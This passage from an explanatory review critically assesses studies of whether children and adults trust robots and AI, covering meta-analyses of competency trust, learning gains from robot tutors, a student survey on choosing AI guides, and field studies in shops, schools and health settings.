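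Counting mistakes as human-like also makes the result hard to interpret, because a mistake is direct evidence that a robot is less competent. In the researchers' analysis of competency trust alone, children appeared to trust robots much more when the robots made mistakes (d = 1.80, interval 0.40 to 3.20). This estimate comes from three measurements in two studies. Stower and colleagues report that one study found no consistent effect of mistakes, and that in the other the robot lost credibility after a wrong hint. A large gain in trust is hard to reconcile with either finding, so the estimate is not good evidence that mistakes make children trust robots more.

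In an earlier meta-analysis, Hancock and others found that adults' trust in a robot depended mainly on its own attributes and performance. This agrees with the experiments in which people adjusted to a robot's accuracy.

### Small samples and missing studies

Stower and colleagues estimated that the typical study in their pool had a statistical power of about 11%, which is its chance of detecting the average effect on children's trust if that effect exists. Studies that compared separate groups had about 40 children, but would need 558 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on competency trust of the estimated size.

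The studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled were larger, averaging 164 people. An experiment comparing two groups of 82 would have about an 83% chance of detecting the average gap in perceived competence (0.46). For the average gap in stated trust (0.11), the chance would again be only about 11%.

A small study that finds "no significant difference" between a robot and a person provides little evidence that the two have the same effect. If it does find a significant difference, the true difference is probably smaller than the one reported, because in a small sample only an unusually large measured difference would reach significance.

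The effect of missing studies is harder to assess. Stower and colleagues asked researchers who had often published on the subject for unpublished results but received none. The results for competency trust were lopsided in a way that suggests some bias, while those for social trust were only slightly lopsided. Tests for this bias are unreliable with so few studies.

### What pupils learn from robots

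Studies of teaching are more numerous. In *Social robots*, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) collected 146 studies in which a physical robot taught a mental skill such as vocabulary or mathematics. They could compare the robot with a control group on a test after the lesson in 78 of these studies, which had 4,819 participants in total.

| What the robot was compared with | Average difference in learning (d) | Standard deviation between studies |
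|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A screen, such as a tablet or a virtual robot | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| A human teacher, with the robot assisting a teacher | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| A human teacher, with the robot teaching alone | −0.06 | 0.40 |

The article gives no confidence intervals for these averages, but the spread and number of results imply intervals of roughly 0.54 to 1.22 for robots that assisted a teacher and −0.22 to 0.10 for robots that taught alone. The averages weight every study equally, regardless of its size or rigor.

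In the results pooled by De Winter and colleagues, pupils scored about as well after a lesson from a robot as after one from a human teacher, so the robots taught them about as much. That makes it strange to conclude, as the paper does, that robots are ineffective as replacements for teachers. The result still doesn't show that a robot could run a class, because most of these lessons covered narrow material under controlled conditions, and robots still struggle with unexpected questions.

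The large benefit from robot assistants is weaker evidence of whether pupils believe robots. A class with both a teacher and a robot has an additional source of help, and the teacher may have more time for individual pupils. By using the robot in the lesson, the teacher also vouches for what it says, so the pupils may have been trusting the teacher.

A test score measures belief imperfectly. A pupil can repeat a word the robot taught without being sure it is right, because nobody offered another answer. In a better test, the robot would contradict a textbook and researchers would record which answer pupils gave.

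To check for publication bias, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, to rate how positively each article described its robot, rather than using a standard test. Articles with larger effects received more positive ratings (a correlation of 0.47). That could happen without any bias, because a successful robot deserves a more positive description. One Japanese study does look like spin, because it reported that a robot was as effective as a human teacher although pupils taught by the robot had learned less (d = −0.85).

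Effects were also larger outside Europe (0.53) than in Europe (0.17), even after adjustment for the type of control group. Enthusiastic reporting could explain this, but so could differences in how schools used the robots. The adjustment did not account for whether the robot assisted a teacher, which made the largest difference.

### Whom people say they would ask

Surveys can cover situations that are hard to stage in a laboratory. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 imaginary situations. For each, the student chose one of five guides: an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The situations included wanting to know what year the light bulb was invented, wanting revenge on someone and wondering whether one was physically attractive.

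Students chose an adult 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time. Their main choice was AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones, much as in the earlier research on children.

Students who had said they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that distrust of people redirects trust towards AI. But the design would produce much the same pattern without any redirection, because students had to choose one of five guides, and a student who ruled out the three humans had only AI and the voice assistant left. That student might not trust AI any more than other students do. A fairer test would let people answer "none of these" or rate how much they would believe each source.

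The sample is also too small and too uniform to represent a population. Forty-five of the 55 students were women, and their average age was 19. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and used many characteristics to predict the choices of few people. The study therefore suggests an explanation for trust in AI but can't show how common that trust is, or whether the same pattern would appear for health advice or news.

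Choosing a guide is more like a child choosing whom to ask than like accepting an answer. None of the students received an answer from the guide they chose, so the study did not measure whether they would have followed or checked it.

People can also rate a machine below its measured usefulness. In a study of mathematics lessons in Dutch secondary education, pupils taught with a robot learned moderately more than the control group (d = 0.55), yet they rated the robot as significantly less useful for the activity. People can also report equal trust in two sources and still prefer one. In research on football refereeing that Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite, people trusted human and robotic decision-makers about equally but consistently favoured the humans because those were familiar and traditional.

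### Robots in shops, schools and health settings

Observation outside the laboratory avoids some of these problems, because people have their own reasons for using the machine. Of the 327 studies pooled by Gelbrich and colleagues, about 65 were field experiments. Their behavioural measures included choices and purchases, which are more informative than ratings. But a customer can buy a coffee from a robot without relying on anything it has said. To learn whether people believe a robot, a researcher would need to record, for example, whether a shopper it directed to aisle 13 for the bathroom went straight there or asked a member of staff first.

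Other research on service robots measures how people feel. *The Robot Human Paradox* (2025) combined 62 studies with 19,668 participants and found that service by robots reduced customers' positive emotions and intentions compared with service by people. Robots did better in embarrassing situations and for practical services. These measures don't show whether customers believed the robots.

In an Austrian shopping mall, Weiss and others did test information that could be wrong. A robot gave 171 children and teenagers a hint during a game, and they later found out whether it was correct. The robot's credibility fell significantly after a wrong hint. This agrees with the laboratory evidence on track records, although the study again measured what people thought of the robot.

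Many studies of children also take place outside laboratories. Of the 20 studies pooled by Stower and colleagues, 11 were in schools, preschools, a daycare centre or a shopping mall. But the robots were there for the research, and in 13 of the 20 studies a hidden person controlled them. Half the sessions lasted about 17 minutes or less, and only two studies followed children over repeated sessions. Meeting a robot once, with a researcher nearby, is very different from asking one questions every day for a year.

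Evidence on health has similar limits. In one study that de Winter and colleagues included, 995 people talked briefly with a robot and then answered three questions about health. Their answers could show what they had learned, but not whether they later acted on it. Stower and colleagues left out studies of children with diabetes in hospitals because illness and stress might change how children respond, but patients would have to believe a hospital robot under those same conditions.

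The clearest record of users checking what a robot told them comes from a 2023 study by Singh and others, described by De Winter and colleagues, in a school with few resources. The robot had a Westernised accent, and pupils relied on a human moderator to confirm what it had said. They may have doubted the robot's answers, or may only have been unsure that they had heard them correctly. Either way, anyone judging the robot by a test at the end of the lesson would have credited it with teaching that partly depended on the moderator.
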